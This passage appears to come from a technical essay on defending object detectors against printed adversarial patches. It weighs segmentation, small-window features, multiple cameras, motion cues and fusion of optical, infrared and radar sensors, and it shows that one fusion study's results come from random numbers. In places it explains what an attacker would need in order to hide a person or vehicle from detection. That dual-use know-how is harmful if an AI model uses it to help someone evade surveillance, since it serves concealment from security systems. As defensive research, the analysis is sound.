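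R-CNN reduced computation by classifying only promising regions, but its rectangular crops would still contain some of the perturbed background around the target. A general segmentation model such as Segment Anything could outline objects without identifying them, and a classifier could then label each outlined region on a plain grey background. The attacker would have to make the segmentation fail instead, which may be harder or easier than fooling the detector. A first test could use the ground-truth outlines in COCO to measure how much accuracy drops when objects are classified without their surroundings. A second could replace those outlines with the ones the segmentation model produces under attack.

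DetectorGuard's small windows suggest another way to avoid the circularity. A feature doesn't depend on the background if its 33-pixel window lies entirely inside the target. A solid target of 100 × 200 pixels contains about 189 such features, and a person in a box that size contains fewer because the body doesn't fill the box. A car 15 pixels long in an aerial image contains none, because it is shorter than the window. The present design then pools features over areas 89 pixels wide, so only large targets would benefit.

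A second camera would see the target against a different background. Yuan and Zhang's printed patches almost never worked at close range from angles of 45 degrees or more, and most defences in Zhang and colleagues' tests did best when the person stood sideways and showed less of the pattern. To hide someone from two cameras at right angles, an attacker would need a suitable surface behind them in each view. A second camera would help more at a street corner than at an airfield, because a sheet on the ground surrounds a parked aircraft when seen from most overhead angles.

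Motion could reveal a target without knowledge of its appearance. Comparing successive frames from a fixed camera shows what has changed, so a person walking past a printed wall would stand out even if the detector missed them in every frame. Xiang and Mittal mention video only as future work. Motion detection wouldn't find a parked aircraft or a bottle on a table, and an attacker with a screen could keep the whole background moving.

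A printed pattern that fools a camera may hardly show up in an infrared or radar image. Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, propose combining all three sensors through a weighted average of their detection probabilities,

$$P = \alpha P_{\text{optical}} + \beta P_{\text{infrared}} + \gamma P_{\text{radar}}$$

with weights that sum to 1 and depend on the weather. If $P$ reaches 45%, a person checks the images. In ten simulated missions, the combination passed that threshold nine times, compared with five for the optical sensor, six for infrared and eight for radar.

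Those results come from averaging random numbers. The simulation drew each sensor's probability under attack at random, mostly between 40% and 60%. A single number drawn evenly from that range exceeds 45% 75% of the time, while the average of three such numbers exceeds it 93% of the time. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether a real pattern would fool the sensors.

Averaging is also a poor rule if an attack blinds one sensor completely. With equal weights, a camera at 0% confidence and two other sensors at 60% average 40%, and the system reports that the area is empty. An alarm whenever the sensors disagree strongly would catch this case, but it would also cause false alarms in fog or rain, when the camera fails without an attacker. Chen and Chu also warn that attackers can target infrared and radar. A sheet that fools all three sensors would need different patterns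 in colour, heat and radio reflection.
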